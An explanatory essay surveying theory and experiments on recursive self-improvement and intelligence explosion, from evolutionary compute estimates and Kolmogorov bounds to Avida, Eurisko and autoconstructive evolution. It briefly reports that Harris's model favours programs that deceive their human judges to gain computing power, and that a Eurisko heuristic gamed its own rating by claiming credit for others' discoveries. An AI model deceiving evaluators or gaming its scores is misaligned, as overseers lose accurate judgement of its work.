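*Information theory and FOOM* (PhilGoetz, 2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to derive a general law from the history of genomes. ("FOOM" is slang for a very rapid increase in an AI's intelligence.) The post measures genetic information by counting *protein domains*, the reusable modules from which cells build proteins. About 64% of known domains existed before complex cells appeared, roughly two billion years ago, so new ones have evolved more and more slowly, while intelligence has risen faster and faster. The post concludes that each additional bit of genetic information produces more intelligence than the last.

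To illustrate this, *Information theory and FOOM* assumes that after a time *t* the accumulated information is *i* = log *t*, while intelligence is proportional to *eᵗ*. Intelligence is then a double exponential of information:

$$\text{intelligence} \propto e^{t} = e^{e^{i}}$$

Science seems to follow the opposite pattern, with each important discovery taking ever more papers and money. The post argues that an AI could discover vastly more than we have from the same scientific data if it drew conclusions as efficiently as evolution turned genetic information into intelligence. The post predicts an enormous increase in intelligence, though not necessarily within six months, because the computing requirements might be immense.

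PhilGoetz calls his own assumptions "irresponsible", and the main problem is his measure. Counting domains is like measuring the information in a library by the number of different words in it. Only about 1% or 2% of the human genome codes for proteins, while natural selection preserves about a tenth. Most of the functional DNA is therefore outside the part that the post counts, as are nearly all the HARs, although the post says that regulatory DNA takes up much less of the genome than coding DNA. Information that controls when and where genes act could have kept growing as new domains stopped appearing, and the double exponential would then come from the choice of measure.

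One commenter added that if a little information could produce a great leap in intelligence, we should expect to find mutations with large positive effects in living people. Studies have instead found hundreds or thousands of variants with tiny effects. This is a fair objection to the idea that a single mutation produced the leap, but many small changes could still have a large total effect, as Hanson's reading of the literature would also lead us to expect.

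### What a short description may have cost to find

In *What Is Thought?* (2004), the computer scientist Eric Baum gives a better account of why a small genome can specify a capable mind. He treats the genome as a compact program that evolution found through an immense number of trials. A short program can handle a great variety of situations only by exploiting regularities in the world, because it is too small to list an answer for each one. This is why it also works in situations that none of our ancestors met. People can learn calculus, for example, because their brains come with useful assumptions about objects, quantities and causes.

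Baum thinks the genome is short because a very long evolutionary search produced it. Finding the most compact program that fits a large body of experience is among the hardest problems in computing, and no known method solves it efficiently in general. The compact network in Shuvaev and colleagues' experiment was a small example. Baum is therefore sceptical of general learning machines, and Hall cites him as a supporter of the argument from inductive bias.

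Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom tried to put numbers on the search in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They asked how much computing it would take to rerun the evolution of nervous systems. Most neurons belong to small animals such as insects, and as a round figure they take 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time, over a billion years. Simulating a very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. To finish the whole history in one year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than life:

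$$10^{25}\ \text{neurons}\times 10^{3}\ \tfrac{\text{operations}}{\text{second}}\times 10^{9} = 10^{37}\ \text{operations per second}$$

A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would need 10¹⁹ years for the same job. Using more or less detailed models of neurons would raise or lower this estimate by many powers of ten. The estimate could be far too low because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. It could also be far too high, because evolution didn't select specifically for intelligence. Much of the selection was for immune systems and other traits that an engineer could ignore, and testing whether a mutation helped took a whole generation.

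The same method gives a much smaller figure for the step from ape to human. If the human line went through 2.4 billion lives after the split, averaging thirty years and 50 billion neurons, simulating them all would take about 10³² operations, compared with about 3 × 10⁴⁴ for the full history. That step is therefore less than a trillionth of the search, so a program that began at the level of an ape would have a far smaller problem than one that began at the level of a worm. Even so, 10³² operations would keep that supercomputer busy for over three million years.

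All of this assumes that Earth was typical. Shulman and Bostrom point out that we can't check this by observing that intelligence evolved here, because only a planet where it did evolve has anyone to make the observation. Perhaps it evolves on only one planet in a trillion, in which case evolution's search for it includes all the planets where it failed. They find some reassurance in other intelligent animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was probably a small worm-like creature more than 500 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems and flexible behaviour. We could ask the question even if octopuses had never evolved, so their intelligence is evidence that luck played a limited part up to that level, but there is no second example at the human level.

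The timing of evolutionary events provides another clue. Yudkowsky illustrates this with burglars who have five hours to open five locks, each of which would normally take longer than that. Among the few who succeed, a lock that takes ten hours on average and one that takes a hundred take about the same time to open, because anyone who spent long on either ran out of time. Similarly, if evolution had to pass several steps that were extremely unlikely within a planet's lifetime, observers should find those steps spread fairly evenly over their past.

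For *n* such steps within a period *T*, the chance that a particular one took less than a time *x* is

$$P = 1-\left(1-\frac{x}{T}\right)^{n}$$

With five steps in 5.5 billion years, the chance that one of them fell within the six million years since our split from chimpanzees is about 0.5%. Yudkowsky concludes that the evolution of humans from chimpanzee-level intelligence was probably about as easy as it looks. He draws the same conclusion about starting from mice, with somewhat less confidence. He allows 50 million years for that, which raises the chance to 4.5%. But small mouse-like mammals had existed for about 200 million years before humans appeared, and any of their lineages could have taken the step. The chance over that period is about 17%, too high to dismiss.

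A step that was hard for evolution might still be easy for an engineer, as the wheel was, and engineers who got stuck below the level of a mouse could study real mice. Yudkowsky himself thinks the gap between spiders and lizards might contain such a step. A program that started with the complexity of a worm would still have to cross that gap.

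## Mathematical results on programs that improve themselves

A mathematical proof applies to every program that meets its assumptions, including programs nobody has written, whereas the history of life provides only one example of increasing complexity, produced by one method. The proof's relevance to a real self-improving program depends on how closely that program would meet the assumptions.

### How much a closed program can add to itself

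Mahoney (2008) asked a mailing list whether anyone had a model of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in a thread called *Is there a model for RSI?* He ruled out genetic algorithms, in which an outside test selects the winners, and simulations in which agents receive information on how to improve. Three months later he posted his own model, which he called "rather trivial", in *A model of RSI*.

Yampolskiy defines self-improvement formally in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. A goal is a rule for scoring a program's output, and a program has that goal if its score keeps rising the longer it runs. Roughly, one version improves on another if it scores higher in the same running time. Given the special input −1, each version prints the code of the next. For example, if the goal is to print large numbers, version 1 might print the number of steps it has run so far, version 2 twice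 that number, version 3 three times, and so on. By this definition the program improves itself without limit, though it would have little practical use.

Anyone who has version 1 and the number *n* can rebuild version *n*. They give version 1 the input −1, run whatever it prints on the same input, and stop after *n* − 1 rounds. These instructions, together with version 1 and the number, make up a program that prints version *n*, so the description length of version *n* can't be greater than theirs. With *K* for description length and *c* for the fixed instructions,

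$$K(P_n) \lesssim K(P_1) + \log_2 n + c$$

A trillion rewrites add about 40 bits, as much as five typed letters, plus a few more bits to mark where the count of rewrites ends. The design of a human differs from that of a worm by up to 78 megabytes, or 624 million bits. To gain that many bits this way, a program would have to rewrite itself so many times that the count would have more than 180 million digits, and the new bits would only record that count.

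One participant in Mahoney's thread objected that the rewriting was an illusion. He compared it to a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The program's list of pending moves keeps changing, and someone who mistakes the list for the program will think the program is rewriting itself. The comparison fits any closed system, in which one fixed program generates all the later versions.

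The bound lapses as soon as something enters from outside, because a description of version *n* then has to include whatever the program took in:

$$K(P_n) \lesssim K(P_1) + \log_2 n + K(\text{input}) + c$$

With one unpredictable bit per rewrite, 624 million rewrites could be enough. Test results count as input only if they depend on something that version 1 did not contain. When a chess program plays against itself, its code and the rules already determine the results, but it gets new information from playing against people. Random numbers also lift the bound, but they add only noise until a test selects which ones to keep.

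### What a closed program can still gain

Yampolskiy takes Mahoney's bound to imply that self-improving programs could gain very little knowledge in practice. This is true of a closed program's knowledge of the outside world, since the program cannot learn the French word for bread by computation alone. But the bound limits description length, and a program can become much more capable while its description hardly grows.

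A short chess program might contain the rules, a simple way to score a position (such as counting the pieces) and an instruction to look *d* moves ahead. Each version prints a copy of itself with *d* raised by one. The first version takes any piece it can, even if it loses its queen on the next move. Later versions avoid such traps, and a version that could search to the end of every possible game would play perfectly. The thousandth version needs only about ten more bits of description than the first, but far more computation. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so each extra move of look-ahead multiplies the work by about 35, or by about six if the program skips lines that can't affect its choice.

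Something similar has happened in practice. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess and let it play against itself. After a few hours on thousands of specialised chips, it was stronger than one of the best chess programs of the day. Its skill was stored in tens of millions of trained numbers. But if its random choices came from a generator with a known starting value, the training code and that value would fully describe those numbers.

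Yampolskiy also argues that no program can deliberately make itself more capable. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem, and it rewrites itself until it can. Then the rewriting was part of how it solved the problem, so it could solve the problem all along. The argument works only if "can solve" means "can solve given unlimited time". A comment in the LessWrong discussion *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* makes the same distinction. An interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs, has a fixed description length but can run a program of any complexity. In that sense a machine can already simulate anything it could build. The machine it builds may still run much faster than the simulation, which matters if the simulation would take billions of years to reach a solution.

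### Speed and intelligence

A faster program may not be a more intelligent one. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a society simulated on a computer along with its entire world. If the computer doubles in speed, the inhabitants become no cleverer and notice nothing, except perhaps that the world outside has slowed down. If only one inhabitant runs faster, she has longer to think about everything she observes, so she probably makes better decisions. But Hutter suspects that anyone can work out only so much from a fixed amount of information.

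The distinction is less clear when there is a deadline. Two chess programs that would choose the same moves given unlimited time can differ greatly in strength when each has a minute per move, because the faster one looks further ahead. Even so, strength grows slowly with speed. If each extra move of look-ahead takes 35 times as much work, a program that runs a thousand times faster can look only about two moves further. Hutter adds that many search and planning programs keep improving with more computation, while learning programs in realistic settings tend to level off below the best possible performance.

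Some tasks also have a ceiling. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a player who never loses, so once a program reaches that standard it can only get faster. Chess has a ceiling too, although reaching it might take much of the matter in the universe. Hutter thinks intelligence in general may also have one. He helped to develop a measure that defines an agent's intelligence as its average performance over all computable environments, weighted towards simpler ones. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no computer can run it. Hutter doubts that humans are near the top of this scale, though he can't rule it out.

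A ceiling above the human level would not affect the animal-to-human argument, but speed matters more to it. Hutter notes that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, but not because they think faster. A simulated worm that ran a million times faster would still do only what worms do. Faster hardware can shorten the search for a better design, which supports premise 2, but it does not supply the design.

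### How long the search takes

Mahoney's bound doesn't include the work needed to find a better version. In *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity*, Chaitin (2010) calculates that work for a very simple kind of evolution. Each organism is a program that prints a whole number and stops, and the larger the number, the fitter the organism. Only one organism exists at a time, and it mutates at random until a fitter one appears and replaces it.

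Chaitin measures progress with the *Busy Beaver* function. BB(*N*) is the largest number that any program of at most *N* bits can print. It grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, because calculating it would require knowing which programs eventually stop, and no general procedure can determine that. No fixed method can therefore exhaust the task Chaitin gives his organisms, which is to produce large numbers. A related function gives the most steps that an idealised computer of a given size can take before stopping. For machines with five internal states, the maximum is 47,176,870, which mathematicians proved only in 2024.

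A mutation in this model is any program that takes one organism and produces another. An *n*-bit mutation has probability 1/2ⁿ, as if each bit were chosen by a coin toss. One possible mutation ignores the current organism and prints the best *N*-bit program. This mutation is about *N* bits long, so it should turn up after about 2ᴺ tries. This is exhaustive search, and each additional bit doubles the time.

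Much faster progress is possible with Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a program written by tossing coins will eventually stop. Its first *N* binary digits are enough to name a number about as large as BB(*N*). Chaitin considers organisms that each contain an estimate of Ω that is slightly too low. Each organism runs every possible program side by side until those that have stopped account for the estimated probability, then prints how many have stopped. A higher estimate gives a larger number, but if the estimate exceeds Ω, the organism runs forever and prints nothing.

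The useful mutations raise the estimate by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Trying them in that order is like weighing a parcel on a balance, starting with the heaviest weight and removing any weight that makes the total heavier than the parcel. Each mutation settles one binary digit, so *N* mutations settle *N* digits. Chaitin calls this "intelligent design", with himself as the designer.

His later result covers the same mutations arriving at random. The *k*th mutation only has to specify the number *k*, which takes few bits, so it occurs about once in every *k* tries, apart from a constant and a slowly growing factor. Mutations that arrive out of order do no harm, and each one recurs. Getting all of them in the right order takes roughly *N*² tries.

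| How mutations arise | Tries needed | *N* = 100 | *N* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 2ᴺ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |
| At random, with progress kept | about *N*² | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Chosen in the right order | *N* | 100 | 200 |

At a billion tries per second, the exhaustive search for 100 bits would take 40 trillion years. The other two searches would reach about the same fitness in a fraction of a second.

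However, the figure of 10,000 leaves out a constant factor that could be enormous. Each useful mutation must also include the code that reads the organism's estimate and raises it, and that code has to arise by chance too. If it takes 100 bits, every wait is 2¹⁰⁰ times longer. Random evolution would then be slower than exhaustive search at *N* = 100 and would overtake it only at about *N* = 114, where neither could finish in practice. Chaitin's theorem describes how the search time grows with *N* and doesn't guarantee that the search is feasible for any particular *N*.

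The model also needs an *oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether a program will ever stop. Chaitin uses it to compare organisms and to remove mutations that would run forever, and he admits that the second use is questionable. Each useful answer supplies one bit of Ω, so the organisms get their new information from the oracle and are not closed in Mahoney's sense. A real program could replace the oracle with a time limit, but it would then reject some good candidates that needed longer.

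Random evolution does so well here because every correct digit of Ω improves on the digits before it, and because the mutations fit the problem. Without such structure, a program has to use something like *Levin search*, which runs all possible programs at once and gives the shorter ones more time. Yampolskiy notes that this method is theoretically optimal but hopeless in practice. If the shortest solution is 100 bits long, the search can take about 2¹⁰⁰ times as long as running that solution. Yampolskiy also cites the *No Free Lunch* theorems, according to which no search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. A self-improving program therefore has to rely on regularities in its particular problem.

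In *A Theoretical Baseline of Recursive Self-improvement*, Wang simulated a restricted kind of self-improving system and found that its running time grew only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For the 2¹⁰⁰ programs of 100 bits, the base-two logarithm is 100, so the growth resembles that of Chaitin's chosen mutations more than that of exhaustive search. But Wang had simplified the system for analysis, and this experimental result doesn't establish how ordinary software behaves.

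Chaitin calls his theory, at best, a sketch of a possible direction. He also describes a version in which organisms name *ordinals*, which extend the counting numbers past the finite ones. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1 and, much later, ω + ω and ω × ω. He could prove only the exponential result for this version, and he suspects that random evolution may not accumulate progress in it at all.

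### Whether a machine can design a more intelligent one

A proof that seems to rule out an intelligence explosion also uses ordinals. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) imagines a machine alone in an empty room, listing what it knows forever. Some of this knowledge is about computer programs that stand for ordinals. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, and a program that prints only other programs of this kind stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all of theirs. Alexander defines the machine's intelligence as the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it knows such a program.

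Adding one repeatedly is not enough to name ω, because someone has to see the pattern and write a program that continues it forever. Naming larger ordinals requires seeing patterns among such patterns. Alexander conjectures that each leap requires greater intelligence than the last.

Now suppose that machine A designs machine B. The proof has three steps:

1. A knows B's code, so it can write a program Q that runs B and prints every program that B ever recognises as standing for an ordinal.
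2. A knows that B never believes a mathematical falsehood, so it knows that everything Q prints really does stand for an ordinal.
3. It follows that Q stands for an ordinal too, one above all those B can name. A knows this, so A is more intelligent than B.

A chain of machines in which each designs the next on these terms must also end, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. From ω, for example, the next step down must be to a finite number such as a million, after which at most a million steps remain. Alexander points out that this result holds even for readers who reject his measure of intelligence, because its statement doesn't involve intelligence.

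The proof is short because its assumptions are strong. The machines have unlimited time and never miss a logical consequence. They know only true things, and a computer could list everything they know. The designer must also know all of its successor's code and know that the successor is never wrong about mathematics.

The last of these assumptions is the least realistic. Alexander cites an earlier theorem by William Reinhardt, which implies that no machine of this kind can know both its own code and its own truthfulness. So if A made an exact copy of itself, it could not know that the copy was truthful, and by Alexander's standard it would fail to endorse a machine as good as itself. Yet copying a program is easy. The theorem therefore limits which successors a machine can certify by proof, not which ones it can build. Programmers routinely accept new software because it passes tests, without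 proving that it has no errors, and humans evolved through natural selection, which involves no certification.

The same difficulty affects the *Gödel machine*, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. It can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change is beneficial. Yampolskiy lists Löb's theorem as an obstacle to this kind of self-improvement, because a sufficiently powerful formal system can't prove its own soundness without being inconsistent. A program that relies on statistical evidence avoids the obstacle, but it will sometimes accept a change that makes it worse.

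Alexander allows an exception when two machines each write half of a third machine's code and keep their halves secret. Neither then knows the whole code, and the third may be more intelligent than both. He also considers whether a machine B could overtake its designer A by learning after its creation. He replies that at any moment B has made only finitely many observations, so somebody could tell A what they were. But A would then have everything B has learned, and a designer without that information could easily fall behind.

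### Evolution on a tree of programs

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) assumes nothing about how well an AI reasons, whereas Alexander's machines reason perfectly about their successors. In Harris's model, each program proposes successors with certain probabilities, and people decide each program's fitness, which is the amount of computing power its descendants receive. Harris represents the possible programs as an infinite tree on which no lineage returns to an earlier program, because an AI might design something quite unlike itself, while DNA mutations are small and roughly reversible.

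Fitness needn't rise in this model. The definition of self-design allows an endless chain of programs, each with one successor, in which fitness falls at every step towards zero.

In the long run, a program's success depends on how fit its descendants are over successive generations. If a program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, its lineage triples once and then stays the same size. If another program has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2, its lineage doubles every generation after the first and is the larger of the two by the third. Harris calls the long-run growth factor the *lineage exponent*. In his model, it corresponds to what this argument calls evolvability.

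Harris then adds two assumptions that guarantee improvement. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only copies itself. A locked copy preserves a good program even if all the program's other descendants are failures. Under these conditions, the average fitness of the population approaches the highest value that any program on the tree can reach. If each program is instead guaranteed only a fixed chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness can fluctuate forever.

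"Reach" here does not account for how many programs must be tested to find a design. The model tracks shares of a population, which can be arbitrarily small, so a design that a program would propose once in 10³⁰ tries immediately gets a share of 1/10³⁰. If that share then grew 1% faster per generation than the rest, it would equal the rest after about 7,000 generations. But a laboratory that tested a million programs per generation would almost certainly never see the design. Harris's theorem describes the eventual outcome without giving a number of generations, and it does not imply that the highest reachable fitness is near human level.

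Fitness in this model also differs from ability. Harris shows that if programs can get more computing power by being useful or by deceiving the people who judge them, evolution favours both usefulness and deception. He suggests allocating computing power by performance on objective tasks instead of by human judgement. Premise 4 needs a similar condition, because a population can keep getting better at gaining resources without getting better at useful work. The model leaves out communication between AIs, and its programs can't change how they design successors in response to what other AIs or people do.

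### A proposed threshold for introspection

Von Neumann thought machines below a certain size could build only simpler machines. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a similar threshold for self-improving software, but define it by ability instead of size. In their view, a system can keep improving without help only if it can simulate its own operation and use the results to change itself.

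Mathematical results on self-improving programs start from a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. He showed that for any procedure that always finishes and turns one program into another, some program behaves exactly like the program the procedure makes from it. It follows that a program can print its own source code without reading it from a file. Such a program consists of a template and an instruction to print the template with a copy of the template inserted. It uses the template twice, much as von Neumann's machine used its description.

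Zhang and colleagues use a procedure that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and produces a modified program. Kleene's recursion theorem implies that some program applies this procedure to itself. The modified program can do the same, which gives a sequence of self-modifying programs.

This answers one of Yampolskiy's objections, that a system would need all its memory to model itself and would face an infinite regress of models inside models. A self-printing program avoids the regress by generating its description when needed instead of storing a complete copy inside every copy. But the objection still applies to a program meant to simulate its entire working memory at full speed. The limit on the number of steps is also essential because without it the simulation might never finish, and Kleene's theorem would not apply.

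The theorem guarantees that a program can refer to itself, but not that it will improve. It applies equally to a procedure that deletes the last line of any code it receives, which would produce a program that gradually deletes itself. Any improvement must come from the steps that evaluate and modify the program, and Zhang and colleagues assume that suitable steps exist. They also prove that no general method can determine whether a modification is an improvement. Yampolskiy makes a related point using Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can test arbitrary programs for a property such as intelligence. He adds that this limit may not apply to programs designed for a known purpose.

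Zhang and colleagues present the threshold as a conjecture and acknowledge that a system above it might still fail to improve. They judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", but they base this on a review of experiments, not on Kleene's theorem. Even if they are right, the threshold applies only to systems that improve without outside help. Animals evolved into humans without simulating their own genomes, because their surroundings determined which variants survived. A program that researchers test and select could improve in the same way.

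### Why the proofs give no dates

These proofs can show what idealised systems could never do, or would eventually do. Their units are bits, tries and generations, none of which has a fixed length in time. A search that needs 10,000 tries would take about 35 days if a programmer could test each change in five minutes, but 5,000 years if each try took six months, as an experiment on an altered mouse might. Experiments are needed to find out how many tries a real program needs and whether that number rises as the program grows.

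## Experiments on evolvability in computer programs

In 1958 R. M. Friedberg of IBM published one of the first attempts to make a computer write programs by trial and error. His procedure made random changes to a program of 64 simple instructions and favoured the instructions that were present when the program succeeded. The tasks were tiny, such as copying a bit from one memory location to another. Marvin Minsky later wrote that the machine solved some of them but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance. Friedberg's program was hardly improvable even at this small size, whereas Premise 3 requires a program to stay improvable as it grows.

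### Why random changes break most code

An old-fashioned program might contain the instruction "jump to line 212". If somebody inserts a line near the top, every later line moves down by one, and every such jump lands in the wrong place. One small edit can therefore disrupt dozens of other lines. In most programming languages, a random change to the text stops the program from running at all.

How much damage a change does to a program depends on the kind of change. In 2014 Eric Schulte and colleagues randomly copied, deleted and swapped whole instructions in 22 programs, most of them production software. Over 30% of the changes made no difference to their test results. Some of those changes may have done damage that the tests missed, but ordinary code is evidently less fragile than its reputation suggests. Friedberg, however, needed changes that improved a program, not merely harmless ones.

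### What makes a system evolvable

Genetic programming applies the breeding methods of a genetic algorithm to whole programs. Altenberg (1994), in *The Evolution of Evolvability in Genetic Programming*, defines evolvability as a population's ability to produce variants fitter than any that exist yet. By this standard, most offspring can be worse than their parents, as long as a few are better. But good parents need to have better offspring than bad parents, because if the fitness of parents and offspring were unrelated, breeding from the best programs would work no better than starting again with random ones.

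In 1972, the theoretical biologist Michael Conrad published the first theory of how evolvability itself could evolve. He emphasised that small changes should have small effects. Swapping one amino acid for another often alters a protein's shape only slightly, and spare amino acids elsewhere can absorb some of the disturbance. Conrad thought conventional computers lacked this tolerance for change. He later argued that no computing system can be easy to program, efficient and highly evolvable at once. Programmers need each instruction to do exactly what the manual specifies, and this exactness makes errors damaging. Neural networks partly avoid this problem. They run on conventional computers, but a small change to one of their parameters usually changes the output only a little. A modern AI system's trained parameters may therefore be easy to improve while the code that trains them remains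 brittle.

*Modularity* limits how far the effects of a change can spread. In 1996 the biologist Günter Wagner, writing with Altenberg, argued that organisms evolve new adaptations more easily if each gene mostly affects one group of related traits. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a random change affects *k* functions, and each has an independent chance *q* of coming through unharmed. The chance that the change does no harm at all is

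$$P = q^{k}$$

If *q* is one half, half the changes that affect a single function are harmless, compared with one in 1,024 of those that affect ten functions and about one in a billion of those that affect thirty. If every new function interacts with all the existing ones, *k* rises with the program's size, and safe changes soon become too rare to find. If the functions stay separate, *k* stays about the same as the program grows. The rate of improvement *r* could therefore fall sharply in the first kind of program but not in the second.

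Changes that have no effect can help too. A genome of 100 DNA letters has 300 variants that differ from it by one letter. Even if none of them is an improvement, if some are harmless, the population can drift to one of those, which has nearly 300 new variants of its own, and then drift again. Another biologist, Andreas Wagner, has used this effect to explain why organisms that tolerate mutations well can also be good at evolving something new. Unusually stable proteins, for example, can survive more mutations on the way to a new function.

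Andreas Wagner also distinguishes between varying an existing property of a system and acquiring a new function. An enzyme might evolve to run its usual reaction faster or slower for millions of years without ever producing a mutant that can catalyse a different reaction. Premise 3 requires new functions, because varying the existing properties of a worm's brain would never turn it into a human's.

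Evolution often produces new functions by duplicating and reusing existing parts. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) collects examples from evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how an embryo's growth affects evolution. In one experiment, a slight change in the control of a fruit fly's *Eyeless* gene produced eye-like structures with light-sensitive cells on its wings. These eyes couldn't see because nothing connected them to the brain, but the fly needed no new genes to build them. Early vertebrates had duplicates of whole clusters of *Hox* genes, which help lay out the body. After a duplication, one copy can keep doing the original job while the other changes.

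Erden also describes how growth adjusts to a mutation. If a bone becomes longer, the surrounding muscles, nerves and blood vessels grow to fit because they respond to signals from nearby tissue. Without this adjustment, a longer leg would require several matching mutations at once.

Conrad suggested that evolvability could build on itself, because a mutation that makes later mutations less damaging can spread along with the improvements it makes possible, even though it may bring no immediate advantage. Altenberg predicted a similar effect within programs. If adding a certain block of code tends to raise fitness, programs with many copies of it will do well, so later programs will consist increasingly of blocks that tend to raise fitness when added. But he also expected programs to change from innovative to conservative code as a population matures, which would count against premise 3.

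Researchers in genetic programming often see evolved programs fill up with code that does nothing, which they call *bloat*. According to one theory, useless code spreads because random changes to it do no harm, so programs that contain more of it have fitter offspring. These programs get longer without gaining any ability, which is the opposite of what premise 4 requires.

### Avida

Avida is a system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for computing time. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how such programs could evolve a function too complicated to arise in a single step.

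Each population began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. At first, copying errors replaced, inserted or deleted an instruction about once in every four or five copies. The designers had made Avida's language robust to such errors. A program jumps to a matching pattern of instructions rather than to a numbered line, so it can still find its target after other lines have moved.

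Programs received extra computing time for performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The hardest function, EQU, takes two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida has only one logic instruction, and EQU requires at least five uses of it. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write had 19 instructions. Performing one of the simplest functions doubled a program's computing time, while performing EQU multiplied it by 32.

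| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations that could earn a reward only for EQU failed to evolve it even though they tested more programs, an average of 21.5 million different ones each, compared with 12.2 million where all nine functions earned rewards. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, and these populations had nothing to guide them towards the ones that perform EQU. No particular simpler function was necessary, because whichever one or two the researchers left unrewarded, at least one population still evolved EQU.

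Lenski and colleagues traced one successful line of descent in full. EQU appeared at its 111th change. Of those 111 changes, 45 improved the program, 48 made no difference and 18 were harmful. The change just before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that change in the first program with EQU, EQU disappeared, so the harmful step had been necessary. The program had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed EQU. Of those 35, 22 also served simpler functions, so EQU relied mostly on reused instructions.

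The researchers anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the intermediate steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps, and that EQU never evolved without them. This is a good defense of evolutionary theory, but it raises the problem of who would supply the steps for self-improving software. In Avida, the researchers chose nine functions and set the reward for each according to its difficulty. Nobody has a comparable list of tests that leads from the abilities of a worm to those of a human.

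Improvements also fell from 41% of the changes in this line of descent up to EQU to 27% of the 233 changes that followed. This is weak evidence about evolvability, because it covers only the winning lineage and the later programs had fewer rewards left to earn. From the 306th change onward, the programs performed all nine functions and could improve only by copying themselves more efficiently. The final program had 83 instructions. With 26 possible instructions at each position, it contained at most 390 bits, or about 49 bytes. The 78 megabytes that may separate a worm from a human are about 1.6 million times as much.

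### AM and Eurisko

The theory of evolvability also helps explain why Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko stopped making progress. AM, which Lenat finished at Stanford University in 1976, started with about a hundred concepts, mostly from set theory, and some 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for inventing concepts and judging how interesting they were. It discovered counting numbers, multiplication and primes, and proposed that every number is a product of primes in only one way. After that, most of its new concepts were pointless.

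Lenat's first explanation was that AM could invent concepts but not heuristics. Its heuristics suited sets and became less useful as it moved on to numbers. He therefore wrote Eurisko, which could apply its heuristics to other heuristics and so change how it searched. In 1981 he used it to design a fleet for a national tournament in a space-war game, and won. He won again the next year, after the organisers changed the rules. But Lenat had sorted through Eurisko's results between runs, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first victory and Eurisko the rest.

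Eurisko was less successful at improving its own heuristics. One new rule got a very high rating without being any better at making discoveries, because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule turned out to be valuable.

In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown gave another explanation, which was in effect about the genotype–phenotype map. AM stored each mathematical concept as a few lines of Lisp, a language in which short programs closely resemble mathematical definitions. For example, a Lisp program can check whether two lists are identical by comparing their first items and then doing the same with the rest of each list. If an edit deletes the comparison of first items, the program checks only whether the lists have the same length, which leads from lists to the idea of number. Heuristics took much more code, so similar edits almost always turned them into nonsense.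 Lenat and Brown's remedy was to divide each heuristic into many small parts, so that small edits would again produce something meaningful.

If this explanation is right, AM's early success depended on Lenat choosing a language suited to elementary mathematics, and a program entering a new field would need to find a new language for it. Lenat later decided that programs needed a large stock of common sense before they could learn much on their own, and spent most of the rest of his career on Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down. His account of AM isn't entirely secure, since Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued in 1984 that his published description did not match the program closely enough to show how it had made its discoveries.

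### Programs that make their own offspring

In most evolutionary systems, a fixed procedure mutates the programs. In *autoconstructive evolution*, a term from the computer scientist Lee Spector, each program contains the code that makes its offspring, so the method of producing variants can evolve too. Avida is a minimal case, since its programs copy themselves but vary only by accident. Spector's programs are written in Push, a language that keeps each kind of data in a separate stack. One stack holds program code, and whatever code a program leaves there can become its child. The child might be a copy of its parent with one part doubled, or a very different program.

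Exact copying is the safest way for a successful program to have successful offspring, so a population can easily fill up with clones. In Harris's mathematical model, programs that only copy themselves help guarantee progress because they preserve good designs. But in a real population with limited room, they can crowd out new designs. Spector's group therefore rejected programs whose children did not vary enough.

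The early autoconstructive systems solved only easy problems. In 2016 Spector and colleagues reported one that could solve a harder test problem, which was to print a text with each space replaced by a line break and count the other characters. A competent programmer could write such a program in a few minutes. The programs' methods of producing offspring seemed to change substantially over a successful run, but the group described this evidence as anecdotal. The experiment shows that a program can evolve both its solution to a problem and its method of producing offspring. To support recursive self-improvement, however, that method would also have to keep getting better from one problem to the next.

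### Mutations that favour simple results

A monkey hitting number keys at random has one chance in 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ of typing the first 15,000 digits of pi. If a computer instead runs what the monkey types as a program in the language C, 133 characters are enough to print those digits. With 95 characters to choose from, the monkey has about one chance in 10²⁶³ of typing that program. This is still extremely unlikely, but it is more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as typing the digits directly. Random changes to a program therefore produce regular results far more often than random changes to the results themselves.

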